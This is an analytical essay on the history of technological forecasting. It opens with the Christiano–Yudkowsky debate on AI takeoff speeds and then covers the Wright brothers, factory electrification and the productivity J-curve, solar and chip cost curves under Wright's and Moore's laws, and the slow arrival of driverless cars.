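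In the follow-up discussion by Christiano, Ngo and colleagues, he distinguished two claims. The first is that making something valuable generally takes a great deal of work. The second, which he holds a little less firmly, is that larger rewards draw more people to a problem, so a small group will rarely find something enormously valuable that everyone else has missed.

Aviation supports the first claim well, but gives less support to the second. The War Department was willing to pay Langley $50,000, so it expected flight to be useful, but scientists like Kelvin and Newcomb stayed away because they thought it was hopeless. Experts can neglect a field because they have misjudged it, and outsiders like the Wright brothers, who made bicycles, may well succeed before them.

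Yudkowsky replied that Christiano could just as easily have used the Wright Flyer, instead of the bomb, as an example of a sudden advance. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, he argues that the Wright brothers invented the first aeroplane that could fly at all, rather than quadrupling the wingspan of one that had failed. He accepts that they built prototypes first, but none of those was an aeroplane that flew at a fifth of the Flyer's speed.

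That is true of powered aircraft with a pilot aboard. But the Wrights had already glided more than 600 feet in 1902, so their best powered flight in 1903 was only about a third longer, and Langley's unpiloted model had flown several times as far in 1896. The Wrights were the first to combine an engine, a pilot and control. That combination appeared abruptly but made almost no difference for several years. So on flight, Yudkowsky has a good case about the capability, and Christiano has a better one about its effects.

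Yudkowsky and Christiano came closer to direct disagreement over the bomb. Yudkowsky predicted that someone could always draw a graph on which nuclear weapons looked like business as usual, for instance by plotting destruction against the whole industry's spending. Christiano did roughly that. He estimated that the United States made up about 35% of the world's munitions spending and that the Manhattan Project took a couple of percent of the munitions total. He said that with a few more years and a few tens of billions of dollars more, the result would have been a significant but "not totally insane" improvement in destruction or deterrence for the money.

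This is a fair description of the economics, and it agrees with AI Impacts' weak evidence on cost. But it leaves out that a single aircraft could now destroy a city, which mattered most to an enemy in 1945. Cost per unit of destruction is a sensible measure for planning a munitions budget, but a poor basis for deciding whether to surrender.

Astral Codex Ten uses an imaginary AI whose effective IQ triples every year to illustrate the general problem. In the year it goes from 5 to 15, somebody publishes a minor paper about a benchmark. In the year it goes from 66 to 200, it transforms society. A historian who later found the right scale would see the same steady growth in both years, but people who lived through the second without knowing what to measure would still have been surprised. The objection applies to Yudkowsky as well, since a critic can always pick a measure on which a gradual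 change looks sudden. A measure is much better evidence if it was chosen before the event.

Rob Bensinger, a colleague of Yudkowsky's, doubted in the follow-up that the history of prototypes could settle the matter. He imagined someone in 1800 who learns that unknown physics will one day allow a bomb that can level a city, and who wonders whether it might destroy the Earth. The answer depends on how the bomb works, and that person could learn almost nothing about this from a list of disappointing first steam engines and telescopes. Richard Ngo, another AI researcher, thought Bensinger was underrating history, which can also show how rarely people make great leaps of insight and how often they overestimate the difference between an old technology and a new one.

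Rohin Shah, who also works on AI safety, would start from the historical frequency. If one technology in twenty had behaved like the bomb, he would give a new one about a 5% chance of doing the same, then adjust that estimate as he learned how the technology worked. If it relied on entirely new physics, that would be a good reason to raise the estimate a lot. In 2021 he saw nothing comparable in AI. Bensinger thought the right comparison was the human brain, because general intelligence had already taken over the world once.

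## Factory electrification, 1880 to 1930: four decades from power station to productivity

Unlike the first aeroplanes, electric power was useful almost as soon as people could buy it. Yet American factories took about forty years to get large productivity gains from it. The economic historian Paul David made this delay famous in *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990), when economists were puzzled that computers were spreading quickly while productivity grew slowly. He argued that an observer in 1900 could have been just as puzzled by the dynamo, the machine that generates electricity.

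David (2000), in *Understanding Digital Technology’s Evolution and the Path of Measured Productivity Growth*, dates Thomas Edison's first central power stations to 1881. At the end of that decade electric motors still made up less than half of one per cent of the power capacity that drove machinery in American factories. Homes were also slow to change. In 1899 only 3% of them had electric light, and 8% of those in towns and cities. Devine, in *An Historical Perspective on the Value of Electricity in American Manufacturing*, gives figures for the whole period:

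| Year | Steam engines | Water power | Electric motors | Output per hour worked (1879 = 100) | Output per unit of capital (1879 = 100) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1889 | 78% | 21% | under 1% | 127 | 78 |
| 1899 | 81% | 13% | 5% | 146 | 70 |
| 1909 | 65% | 7% | 25% | 167 | 59 |
| 1919 | 39% | 3% | 53% | 187 | 49 |
| 1929 | 16% | 1% | 78% | 322 | 75 |

David says electric motors passed the 50% mark in the 1920s, while Devine's figures give a slightly earlier date. Either way, the large productivity gains came afterwards. Between 1919 and 1929, manufacturers increased output by 64% while using 5% fewer hours of work and only 8% more capital. Output per hour rose 72%, compared with 12% in the previous decade.

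### A new motor on the old shafts

Before electricity, a factory usually had one large steam engine or water wheel. It turned an iron or steel shaft, about three inches thick, that ran along the ceiling for the length of the building. Leather belts carried the motion from this line shaft to shorter shafts, and from those to the machines, which had to stand in rows parallel to the line shaft. In taller buildings, more belts ran through holes in the floors, and fire could spread through the same holes. The whole network turned from morning until night, however few machines were in use (Devine 1983, *From Shafts to Wires*). A broken shaft could stop a room or the entire factory.

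The first manufacturers to use electric motors, from about 1883, put a motor where the steam engine had been, belted it to the existing shaft, and changed little else. In 1895, one motor drove 1,200 looms this way at a textile mill in Taftville, Connecticut.

Small workshops often saved money by buying electricity from a central station, because a small steam engine burned 7 to 10 pounds of coal to produce one horsepower for an hour, while a large one could do it with 1.5. Printers and clothing makers also liked electric motors because they were clean and ran at a steady speed. A large factory with an efficient steam engine had less reason to switch, unless it could bring in cheap water power from a distance, as the Taftville mill did.

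In the 1890s some firms began dividing their machines into groups, each with its own motor and a short shaft. General Electric's works in Schenectady, New York, used 43 such motors. Managers could now switch off a department that had no work, and architects had more freedom. In 1897 one Connecticut company built a factory with workshops in six wings at right angles to the main building, which would have been very awkward to power from a single shaft.

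Group drive, as engineers called it, typically used 20–25% less coal than the old system. But fuel for power was only about 0.5% to 3% of the cost of making a product. By the same reasoning as Amdahl's law, even free fuel would have cut that cost by at most about 3%.

### A motor on every machine

The larger gains came when manufacturers removed the shafts altogether and gave each machine its own motor, an arrangement called unit drive. They could then place machines in the order of the work, so materials travelled a shorter distance between steps. With no shafts or belts overhead, travelling cranes could lift heavy parts anywhere in the building. Roofs could be lighter because they no longer had to hold up the shafting. Firms also had less reason to build multi-storey factories, which they had done partly to avoid very long shafts. Single-storey factories were cheaper to build and made materials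 easier to move.

At the US Government Printing Office, managers fitted in forty more presses without enlarging the building. In 1901 the engineer F. B. Crocker summarised reports from many factories and said electric driving often increased output by 20–30% or more with the same floor space, machinery and number of workers. The superintendent of the Baldwin Locomotive Works said he would have installed motors even if they had needed several times as much power as the shafts.

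Someone who compared only power costs could easily have missed this. Unit drive required five to seven times as much total motor capacity as group drive, because each motor had to handle its own machine's peak load, while machines that shared a motor rarely all needed full power at once. Most engineers in the 1890s therefore advised against individual motors for all but the largest machines, and one was still defending group drive in 1926.

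### Old buildings, expensive power and scarce experience

A firm with a sound multi-storey mill could not get the full benefit of unit drive without rearranging or replacing it. The old equipment still worked, and the firm had already paid for it. Devine mentions a shoe factory in Maine where an electric motor was still turning line shafts in 1962. Expanding firms had an easier choice because they were going to put up new buildings anyway.

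Electricity also took a long time to become cheap. By David's figures, its price after inflation fell by only 1.3% a year from 1892 to 1902, by 6.8% a year over the next decade, and by 10% a year from 1912 to 1920. It took so long partly because engineers did not have all the main components of a general supply system, which could send power from large stations to distant factories and tramways, until about 1902 or 1903.

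Firms also needed people who knew how to design factories for electric power. Engineers and architects had learned to arrange a plant around its shafts, and they could gain experience with electric designs only as manufacturers paid for new plants. David considered this shortage of experience another important cause of delay.

Some engineers saw clearly where factory electrification was heading. In 1904 the engineer G. S. Dunn was "perfectly confident" that even very small machines would soon have their own motors. At the time, electric motors of every kind supplied about 11% of factory power. David calls this mistake "technological presbyopia", after the long-sightedness that comes with age, because people who make it see a technology's distant future well but the obstacles just ahead badly.

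### How much of the surge came from electricity?

David compared industries and found that total factor productivity growth in the 1920s was strongly associated with the move to unit drive. Total factor productivity is output relative to labour and capital combined, so it rises when firms produce more with the same workers and equipment.

That is good evidence that electricity helped, but the gains manufacturers reported are too small to explain the whole surge. Even if every factory had raised its output per worker by 30%, the upper end of Crocker's usual range, between 1919 and 1929, that would account for less than half of the 72% increase in output per hour, and many factories had installed motors before 1919. Measuring from 1919 may also exaggerate the surge, because it was a disrupted year just after a war.

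Manufacturers were also making other changes at the time. Over five years in the early 1920s, Ford cut the time between mining ore and finishing a car from 14 days to 3.4, largely by controlling its own mines, ships and railway freight and holding smaller stocks. The business historian Alfred Chandler emphasised the salaried managers who were learning to coordinate companies of this size. Motors and electric cranes made some of these changes easier, so it may not be possible to separate the effects cleanly. It is safer to say that electricity made a reorganisation possible than that it caused a 72% gain.

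### Solow's paradox

In 1987 the economist Robert Solow remarked, "You can see the computer age everywhere but in the productivity statistics." American total factor productivity had grown by about 1.4% a year from 1929 to 1966, but by only 0.04% a year from 1966 to 1989. The contrast between rapid innovation and slow measured growth became known as the productivity paradox, or Solow's paradox.

David answered that it was too early to be disappointed. Computers provided 0.56% of the services that American businesses got from their equipment in 1979 and 13.8% in 1990. On that measure, computers had spread about as far through the economy by the late 1980s as electricity had through manufacturing at the start of the century. David wrote in *Computer and Dynamo* that people in 1900 might have said that dynamos were "everywhere but in the economic statistics".

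Just as factories had attached electric motors to their old shafts, many companies in the 1980s bought personal computers and ran software that made them imitate the display terminals of an existing mainframe, which left the work much as it was. The personal computer's flexibility was part of the problem, because it displaced single-task machines such as dedicated word processors, and each business then had to adapt a general-purpose machine to its own needs. Training, support and other costs of ownership could come to ten times the purchase price.

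Other economists thought that the statistics missed real improvements, or that enthusiasts had oversold computers. David thought both explanations were partly right, but that measurement errors could not explain the whole slowdown. Zvi Griliches had pointed out that industries whose output is hard to measure, such as finance and construction, were becoming a larger part of the economy. Their average share of private output rose from about 50% in 1947–69 to 60% in 1969–90, but this shift accounted for less than 12% of the slowdown he was trying to explain.

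### The productivity J-curve

The slow transition David described leads to one kind of measurement error. When a firm pays its staff to learn a new system and reorganise their work around it, national accounts include the wages as a cost but leave out what the firm gets for the money, which is mostly knowledge and better routines.

*The Productivity J-Curve* (Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson, 2021) explains how this kind of reorganization distorts productivity statistics. Suppose a company has 100 workers who make 100 units a day. If it moves ten of them to redesigning the production process, output drops to 90 and measured productivity falls by 10%, although the ten are producing something valuable. When the redesign is finished, they return to their old jobs and the company makes 115 units. Measured productivity is now 15% higher than at the start, and the statistics count all of that as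 a free improvement, although part of it is the return on the earlier investment. Measured productivity is therefore too low at first and too high later, and its graph dips and then rises like the letter J. Using estimates of the unrecorded investment that accompanies computer hardware and software, the paper calculates that American total factor productivity was about 16% higher than the official measure by the end of 2017.

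Output per unit of capital, shown in the last column of Devine's table, fell from 78 in 1889 to 49 in 1919 and then recovered to 75, a pattern that resembles a J-curve. Group drive may have contributed to the fall, since firms bought motors and kept most of the shafting. But this ratio had also fallen by more than a fifth in the 1880s, when factories had hardly any motors, so electrification cannot be the main explanation for the whole decline.

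The theory is less useful for forecasting because, for several years, a company reorganising around a technology that will pay off can look exactly like one wasting money on a technology that won't. David similarly warned that firms in such a transition also spend money on approaches that fail.

Some evidence on AI now comes from *The Rise of Industrial AI in America* (McElheran et al., 2025), which uses data on American manufacturers collected with the US Census Bureau for 2017 and 2021. Using AI in production made businesses less productive and less profitable in the short run, and they held more half-finished goods. The losses were concentrated in older businesses, where about a third of the loss came from abandoning structured methods of managing production. Businesses that had adopted AI before 2017 later grew faster than others.

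This fits a J-curve, but the later gains apply only to businesses that survived, so the upward part is less certain than the dip. The data also end before the release of ChatGPT and cover AI in factories, so they provide little evidence about chatbots or software agents, which a firm can start using with much less new equipment.

### Steam's late contribution

Growth accounting can also explain slow effects without assuming any missing investment. Economists estimate how much a type of equipment adds to growth by multiplying the growth rate of its stock by the share of national income that the equipment earns. In the late 1980s and early 1990s, American businesses increased their computer hardware by about 17% a year, but hardware earned only about 0.9% of national income, so it added roughly 0.15 percentage points to annual growth. Software added about 0.1 percentage points. Daniel Sichel,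 who made these estimates, concluded that nobody should have expected more from what was still such a small part of the economy. David replied that this could not explain why total factor productivity had almost stopped growing.

Crafts (2004), in *Steam as a General Purpose Technology*, used growth accounting to study the steam engine in Britain. He found that steam contributed very little to productivity growth before 1830 and contributed most after 1850, roughly a century after James Watt improved the engine. Early engines used a lot of coal, and water power was cheaper for many purposes. The delay was longer than for electricity, even though Watt's engine was a commercial success in his lifetime.

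### Does the comparison with computers hold?

Jack Triplett objected that computer prices had fallen so much faster than electricity prices that the timing of one was a poor guide to the other. David answered with Sichel's estimate that the price of computer services, which include software, fell by 7.9% a year from 1987 to 1993, close to the rate at which electricity prices fell after 1902. Triplett thought the estimate was too low because it did not fully reflect improvements in computers sold with software. David doubted that users got the full benefit of faster processors, since new software used up much of the extra speed.

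Both men were comparing prices, but David's better reply was that price alone did not determine the pace. Manufacturers had to change their buildings, machines and working methods before they could make full use of electricity, and cheaper power sped up these changes only a little. Similarly, a business that gets faster computers but keeps its old procedures can't make full use of them.

David also defended the comparison by arguing that computers had not spread much faster than electric motors. On the simplest measure they had, taking 18 years (the last few by extrapolation) to go from about 0.5% to 38% of equipment services, while electric motors took 25 years to make the same advance in factory power. David preferred to count only the motors that drove machinery on the factory floor. He calculated that their share had grown by 26.2% a year between 1899 and 1914, almost exactly the rate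 for computers between 1979 and 1997. Such a close match depends heavily on what one counts, and David himself warned that statistical coincidences of this kind are usually just coincidences.

He was also careful about prediction. If a cost-saving technology spreads along the usual S-shaped curve, its largest effect on productivity growth comes after adoption passes the halfway mark. Adoption is fastest around that point, and because costs have already fallen, each further saving is a larger proportion of what remains. This was a good reason not to give up on computers in 1990, but it did not mean that a productivity surge had to follow or that it would take as long as the one from electrification. Both depended on decisions that businesses and governments had yet to make.

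American productivity growth revived in the second half of the 1990s. In *Does the “New Economy” Measure Up to the Great Inventions*, the economist Robert Gordon accepted that growth in 1995–99 was faster than the average for 1913–72. But after removing the effect of the business cycle, he found no improvement in the trend across the 88% of the private economy outside durable-goods manufacturing, the sector that includes computer makers. He attributed this to the limitations of computers and the internet compared with earlier inventions. In the 1920s, by contrast, productivity surged throughout manufacturing, including in industries that used electric motors but did not make them.

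## Solar panels and computer chips: smooth trends built from irregular advances

Computers became cheaper and better at a steady pace in the 1990s, even as economists argued about their effect on productivity. Solar panels have also become cheaper at a fairly steady pace. Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, report that the price of a watt of solar capacity fell from $256 in 1956 (about $1,910 in 2013 dollars) to 82 cents in 2013. From 1980 to 2013, it fell by about 10% a year on average. Someone who knew nothing about solar cells would have made better forecasts than many specialists by extending that trend. This is the best evidence that technology doesn't always take people by surprise.

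### Wright's law and Moore's law

In 1936 the aircraft engineer Theodore Wright published a study of how the cost of an aeroplane fell as factories built more of them. Wright's law, also known as the learning curve or experience curve, is:

cost = *a* × *x*^(−*b*)

Here *x* is the number of units that producers have made so far, *a* is the cost of the first one, and *b* sets how quickly the cost falls. Doubling *x* multiplies the cost by 2^(−*b*). *The Role of Design Complexity in Technology Improvement* (McNerney, Farmer and colleagues, 2009) gives 0.32 as a typical value of *b*. Since 2^(−0.32) is about 0.80, each doubling of total output cuts the cost by about 20%. Compared with the 100th unit, the 200th costs about 80% as much and the 400th about 64%. Ten doublings, which multiply output by 1,024, leave about 11% of the original cost. Each further 20% cut takes more units than the last,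 from one extra unit for the first cut to another million once producers have made a million.

Moore's law was originally an observation by Intel co-founder Gordon Moore that the number of transistors manufacturers could fit on a chip doubled about every two years. Researchers who study technology costs use the name more loosely, for any cost that falls by a fixed percentage each year. If costs fall with time, as in this looser version, a government can wait for solar panels to become cheap, but if they fall with production, it can get cheap panels sooner by paying people to install expensive ones.

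The data make it hard to tell which law is right. When output grows at a steady rate, it doubles at regular intervals, and Wright's law gives the same forecasts as Moore's. Way, Ives and colleagues (2022), in *Empirically grounded technology forecasts and the energy transition*, found that the energy supplied by solar panels grew by an average of 44% a year for 30 years. If total output grows at that rate and *b* is 0.32, the cost falls by 11% a year, close to the 10% that Farmer and Lafond found for solar modules. Lafond, Bailey and colleagues (2017), in *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?*, note that cause and effect may be partly reversed, since people buy more of a product when it gets cheaper.

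### How well the lines predict

Researchers test these laws by hindcasting. They pick a year in the past, fit a line using only earlier data, and compare its forecasts with what happened next. In *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013) tested six formulas this way on 62 technologies, with 10 to 39 years of data on each. Wright's law forecast best, and Moore's law was a close second. A formula that combined the two fitted the past well but predicted so badly that the researchers dropped it from the comparison.

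Errors grew the further ahead the forecasts were made, with the square root of the logarithmic error rising by about 0.025 for every extra year. In their solar forecast, which used data ending in 2009, they expected electricity from household solar panels to cost 6 cents per kilowatt-hour in 2020, with an expected error range of 3 to 12 cents. For 2030, they expected 2 cents, with a range of 0.4 to 11 cents.

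Farmer and Lafond made more than 6,000 hindcasts, up to 20 years ahead, each from only six years of costs. In the simplest version of their model, the expected squared error is proportional to

*τ* + *τ*²/*m*

where *τ* is the number of years ahead and *m* is the number of yearly changes used to estimate the trend. The first term comes from unpredictable shocks that pile up over time, and the second from having the slope slightly wrong. With *m* = 5, the sum is 10 for a forecast five years ahead and 100 for one twenty years ahead, so the typical error (its square root) is about three times as large. With 33 yearly changes, the twenty-year figure drops to 32. The actual squared errors were about twice what this simple version gives, probably because good years tend to follow good years and bad years follow bad ones. Once they allowed for this, the errors matched the model well.

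When they applied the method to solar modules, they found only about a 5% chance that the 2030 price would be as high as the 2013 price. Their numbers also imply a central forecast for 2030 of about 15 cents a watt, with a 95% range from about 2 cents to a little over a dollar. That is precise enough to bet that solar power will get cheaper, but not to decide whether a particular factory will make money.

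There are two reasons to be careful with these results. Farmer and Lafond began with 66 technologies and dropped 13 that showed no statistically significant improvement, so their tests cover technologies that were already known to be getting cheaper. Rates also differ enormously, as these figures from their data show:

| Technology | Years of data | Average yearly change in cost |
|---|---:|---:|
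| DNA sequencing | 13 | −57% |
| Transistors | 38 | −39% |
| Solar modules | 34 | −10% |
| Danish wind turbines | 20 | −4% |
| Milk (US) | 79 | −2% |
| Crude oil | 23 | +1%, no clear trend |

Way and colleagues say that the vast majority of technologies, like oil, have had roughly constant costs after inflation. Carbon capture has not become cheaper in 50 years of commercial use, and nuclear power has become more expensive. So a forecaster first needs evidence that a technology is one of the few whose costs fall.

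The other reason is that tests of Wright's law usually assume the forecaster knows future production. A real forecaster has to predict that too, and official forecasts for solar power got it badly wrong.

### Solar forecasts and what people installed

Way and colleagues collected 2,905 projections of how fast the cost of solar power systems would fall between 2010 and 2020, all from the large energy models that inform climate policy. The average projected decline was 2.6% a year, and every projection was below 6%. Costs actually fell by 15% a year, which left a system in 2020 at about 20% of its 2010 price, compared with 77% at the average projected rate.

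The modellers did not intend these projections as forecasts. They added minimum costs and limits on growth because otherwise their models would have projected solar panels being installed faster than seemed possible. Real costs then repeatedly fell below the supposed minimums. In 2010, another group published a forecast for 2020 that used Wright's law with no such limits, and it was much closer.

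Asking experts directly did not work much better. *Comparing expert elicitation and model-based probabilistic technology cost forecasts* (Meng et al., 2021) checked earlier forecasts for six energy technologies against actual costs in 2019. The trend formulas were more accurate than the experts, but every method underestimated progress in almost every technology. The energy researcher Ajay Gambhir told Quartz that experts risk "getting laughed out of the room" if they predict that costs will fall 80% in ten years, even though solar costs had already fallen that fast.

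Forecasts of installations were also too low. *A quick investigation of solar PV projections* discusses a well-known graph by the researcher Auke Hoekstra, which shows the International Energy Agency's (IEA) projections from successive annual reports. Each year the agency raised its starting point to match the latest installations and projected that they would stay about level, but they grew every year. Commercial forecasts were too low as well. According to PV Tech, the research firm BloombergNEF predicted in 2019 that the world would install 124 to 157 gigawatts (GW) in 2021, and later raised its forecast to between 160 and 209 GW.

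Counts of the solar capacity added in 2025 vary with the method. *Snapshot of Global PV Markets 2026* (2026), from the IEA's solar research programme, IEA PVPS, gives 698 GW, including 90 GW that experts estimated. The trade body SolarPower Europe counted 664 GW, according to pv Europe, and the IEA itself counted 605 GW, according to pv magazine's *The world added 605 GW of new PV capacity in 2025* (2026). The world took more than 40 years to install its first 1,000 GW and has tripled that total to about 3,000 GW in the last four years.

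The IEA's 2025 outlook again included a scenario in which yearly solar installations stay near their 2024 level, averaging about 540 GW until 2035. The agency's own count for 2025 was already higher, but growth is slowing. Installations grew by 93% in 2023, 28% in 2024 and 16% in 2025, as pv magazine reports, and SolarPower Europe expects them to fall by 8% in 2026, which would be the first drop in over two decades. The IEA's scenario may be about right this time. Exponential growth in any product has to end eventually, but we can't tell when from the past trend. Under Wright's law, costs would also fall more slowly once it ended.

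### What happened under the solar curve

The solar price curve looks much less smooth up close. In the mid-2000s, panel makers ran short of purified silicon, which they had mostly bought from suppliers to the chip industry. In 2008, buyers without long-term contracts paid more than $400 a kilogram, up from around $30 a few years earlier. Panel prices stopped falling and for a time rose. Nagy and colleagues noted in 2013 that industry experts considered the recent rise in costs a temporary departure from the trend. The experts were right, because new silicon plants opened and prices dropped steeply. But someone looking only at prices from 2004 to 2008 could easily have concluded that solar power had stopped improving. Silicon ran short again in 2021, and prices rose for a while.

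The cells changed too. For decades most manufacturers covered the back of a cell with a plain layer of aluminium, which lost some of the cell's energy. Researchers at the University of New South Wales in Australia built a better design in the 1980s, with a thin insulating layer behind the silicon, but manufacturers did not adopt it widely until the 2010s. By about 2024 most had moved on to another design. The curve seems to show continuous improvement even though it includes this deployment lag of about thirty years.

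Governments created much of the demand. In 2000 Germany began guaranteeing people who installed solar panels a high price for their electricity for 20 years. Chinese companies built factories to supply this market, often with help from local governments. China later became the largest customer as well, installing 57% of the world's new solar capacity in 2025, by SolarPower Europe's count. In 2024 the world's factories could make nearly twice as many panels as they produced, according to SaurEnergy's *1,700 GW of Renewable Projects Stalled Worldwide Due to Grid Constraints*. Some of the recent fall in prices may therefore come from manufacturers selling off surplus stock, and it might not last.

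Politics can also slow the curve. In 2025 the IEA cut its forecast for growth in renewable capacity by 2030 from 5,500 GW to 4,600 GW. RTÉ's *IEA trims renewables outlook as US policy shifts* attributes this mainly to the early end of US tax incentives and other changes in US rules, and partly to weaker prospects in China. Someone who extended the price line in 2000 would have forecast prices well without foreseeing any of these events, but only because governments kept paying for panels while they were expensive.

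### Chips after clock speeds stopped rising

Moore's law for chips also covers several changes of method. *The real cost of sequencing* describes it as a series of overlapping S-curves, in which each technique improves, levels off and is replaced by another. The industry planned its research around the law, so the trend was partly a target that companies worked to meet. Meeting it became expensive. A related rule of thumb is that the cost of building a chip factory doubles about every four years.

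For a long time, smaller transistors also made chips run faster. A processor's clock speed is the number of basic steps it takes each second. In personal computers, it rose from about 33 million in 1990 to just over 3 billion in 2003. In 2016 an ordinary desktop processor ran at about 4 billion steps per second, whereas growth at the earlier rate would have brought it to around 300 billion.

The obstacle was heat. The power a transistor uses is roughly proportional to *C* × *V*² × *f*, where *C* is its capacitance (how much charge it holds per volt), *V* is the voltage and *f* is the clock speed. When engineers made a transistor 30% smaller in each direction, its capacitance fell to 0.7 of its old value, and they could traditionally lower the voltage by the same proportion and raise the clock speed by a factor of 1.4. The transistor then used 0.7 × 0.49 × 1.4, or about half, as much power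 as before. It also took up about half the area, so a square millimetre of chip got no hotter.

By about 2005, chipmakers could not lower the voltage much further because transistors leaked too much current when switched off. At a fixed voltage, a smaller, faster transistor uses about as much power as the old one, so fitting twice as many in the same space doubles the heat.

Engineers could still add transistors to a chip, and they used them to build several processors instead of one faster one. Graphics chips, which already did many calculations at once, took this much further. Programs that had to work in sequence no longer got much faster with each new computer because, as Amdahl had argued in 1967, extra processors don't speed up sequential work. Programmers who could divide their work among many processors kept gaining, including the researchers who trained neural networks, which need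 enormous numbers of similar calculations. In 2003, extending the trend in transistor counts would have given accurate forecasts for many more years, but the trend in clock speed was about to end.

### Why irregular advances can produce a regular trend

McNerney and colleagues offer a simple model of how this happens. The simplest case is a product with one part, whose cost is between 0 and 1. Engineers try new versions with random costs in that range and keep a version only if it is cheaper. Half of all attempts succeed when the part costs 0.5, but only one in ten succeeds when it costs 0.1. Each success halves the cost on average, but the next one takes about twice as many attempts. After *t* attempts the average cost is 1/(1 + *t*), which is close to Wright's law with *b* = 1 if each unit produced brings one attempt.

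Changing one part of a product usually means changing others. A more powerful motor, for example, may need a stronger frame. If each change affects *d* parts, it is worth keeping only if it lowers their combined cost, which happens less often when *d* is larger. A design with more connections between its parts therefore improves more slowly. In the model, *b* becomes 1/(*γd*), where *γ* measures how hard it is to improve a single part. With *γ* = 1 and *d* = 3, each doubling of attempts cuts the cost by 21%, close to the usual figure for real products.

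The model can produce steady progress or long delays, depending on how many parts are holding the product back. In one simulated design with seven parts, four tied for slowest to improve. Those four eventually made up most of the cost, but they improved at different times, so the total cost fell fairly smoothly. In another design, one part improved much more slowly than the rest, like Hughes's reverse salient. The total cost stayed flat for long periods and then dropped suddenly whenever an attempt to improve that part succeeded.

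The paper explains how smooth trends could arise, but it did not test this explanation on real designs. The engineers in its model also try things blindly and never change how the parts fit together, whereas real engineers did change this when they put several processors on a chip. But the model does show that a smooth curve is not evidence of smooth underlying progress, and that a product with one part that is hard to improve should be harder to forecast than a product with several such parts.

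### What a cost trend leaves out

Forecasters often have no trend to extend for a new technology. *Experience rates of current and future geothermal power technologies* points out that an experience curve needs data on past deployment, which a new technology does not have. Knowing the learning rate may not be enough either. *The structure of technological learning* finds that projections for electrolysers, machines that make hydrogen from water, differ substantially at the same learning rate, depending on assumptions such as how much companies in different regions learn from one another.

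A reliable price forecast also doesn't predict how people will use the product. The first practical use of solar cells was on the satellite Vanguard I in 1958, when they were far too expensive for a house. Extending the trend gives a rough date for any later price, but it doesn't show which price would persuade a householder or a power company to buy. That depends on the price of other electricity and on the other costs of a solar installation, which Farmer and Lafond note have not fallen as fast as the cost of modules.

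Solar panels work only in daylight, so a grid with many of them also needs storage or other power stations for the evening, and cables to carry the midday surplus elsewhere. TaiyangNews' *IEA PVPS* quoted analysts who said the industry was now focusing less on module costs and more on storage, grid connections and "curtailment", which is when a plant's owner has to reduce its output because the grid has no use for the power. Solar panels supplied just over 8% of the world's electricity in 2025. The IEA estimated that year that grid constraints were holding up 1,700 GW of renewable power projects, more than twice the capacity of the solar panels installed in 2025.

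## Driverless cars: from desert races to a limited commercial service

In the 2010s, people forecasting driverless cars had some impressive demonstrations but no commercial record to extend, whereas solar forecasters had decades of prices. Several companies promised driverless cars for dates between 2017 and 2020. Waymo, a sister company of Google, operates the largest American service. As of late 2026, it has about 4,000 cars that drive with nobody at the wheel, but only in parts of 15 cities.

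### Three races and ten routes

In March 2004 the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds research for the American military, offered $1 million for the vehicle that drove itself fastest along a 142-mile course in the Mojave Desert. None finished. The best, from Carnegie Mellon University, got stuck after a little over seven miles. Nineteen months later, in October 2005, five vehicles completed a 132-mile course, proving wrong anyone who had written off the technology after the first race. Stanford University's vehicle won in just under seven hours.

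The main problem in the desert races was following a road. DARPA gave each team a file of map coordinates shortly before the start, and the vehicle had to stay on the track and avoid rocks and ditches. The 2007 Urban Challenge, held on the streets of a disused air base in California, added traffic, so vehicles had to notice other cars, predict their movements and take turns at junctions. Six of the eleven finalists completed the course, which was about 60 miles long and had no pedestrians, cyclists or traffic lights.

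Google started its own project in 2009 under Sebastian Thrun, who had led the Stanford team. Its engineers chose ten demanding 100-mile routes in California, and within about two years their cars had driven every one without the safety driver taking over. But the engineers could try each route as often as they liked until they had one clean run, while a taxi has to drive without error on nearly every trip, on streets and in conditions its makers did not choose.

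### The promises and what followed

| Forecast made | By | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2012 | Sergey Brin, Google | Ordinary people would ride in driverless cars within five years | Selected Phoenix residents could ride in 2017, usually with a safety driver |
| 2013 | Nissan | Several affordable self-driving models by 2020 | Nissan sold only systems that assist a driver |
| 2016 | Elon Musk, Tesla | A drive across the United States with no use of the controls by the end of 2017 | Tesla missed the date |
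| 2017 | General Motors | A driverless taxi service in large cities in 2019 | Its subsidiary Cruise began charging for driverless rides in 2022 |
| 2018 | Waymo | Up to 20,000 electric Jaguars over the next few years, enough for about a million trips a day | About 4,000 cars of all kinds in October 2026 |
| 2019 | Elon Musk, Tesla | Over a million robotaxis on the road in 2020 | Tesla began a small service in Austin in 2025, with an employee in each car |

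Brin's forecast came closest, if a ride with a safety driver counts. In October 2020, Waymo opened a fully driverless service to the public in part of the Phoenix area.

Cruise got further than most of Waymo's rivals before it failed. In August 2023 a California regulator allowed both companies to run paid driverless services in San Francisco at all hours. That October a car with a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise car. The Cruise car hit her and stopped, then tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet, because its software had not recognised that she was underneath. California suspended Cruise's permits later that month and accused the company of withholding part of the video of the crash. Cruise took its driverless cars off the road. In December 2024 General Motors stopped funding the taxi business, on which it had spent more than $10 billion.

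### Why rare events dominate

Most driving is repetitive, so good demonstrations came early. A test fleet might go years without encountering a particular rare situation, such as a person trapped under the car. Each such situation is very unlikely, but there are so many that together they are fairly common.

Suppose there are 1,000 kinds of unusual situation and each occurs once in 10 million miles. A car would then meet one of them about every 10,000 miles, perhaps once a year for an ordinary motorist. *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND report by Kalra and Paddock, says that Google's cars drove themselves about 1.3 million miles from 2009 to 2015. At these invented rates, the cars would have met about 130 unusual situations, nearly all of different kinds, and almost 900 kinds would never have come up. Engineers can simulate unusual situations, but only those that someone has thought of.

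Proving that the cars are safe is a separate problem, and Kalra and Paddock worked out how much driving it would take. If a car has a probability *F* of causing a death in any given mile, its chance of driving *n* miles without one is (1 − *F*)^*n*. To be 95% confident that it is at least as safe as human drivers, it has to drive so far without a death that a car with the human death rate would have only a 5% chance of doing the same:

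*n* = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − *F*)

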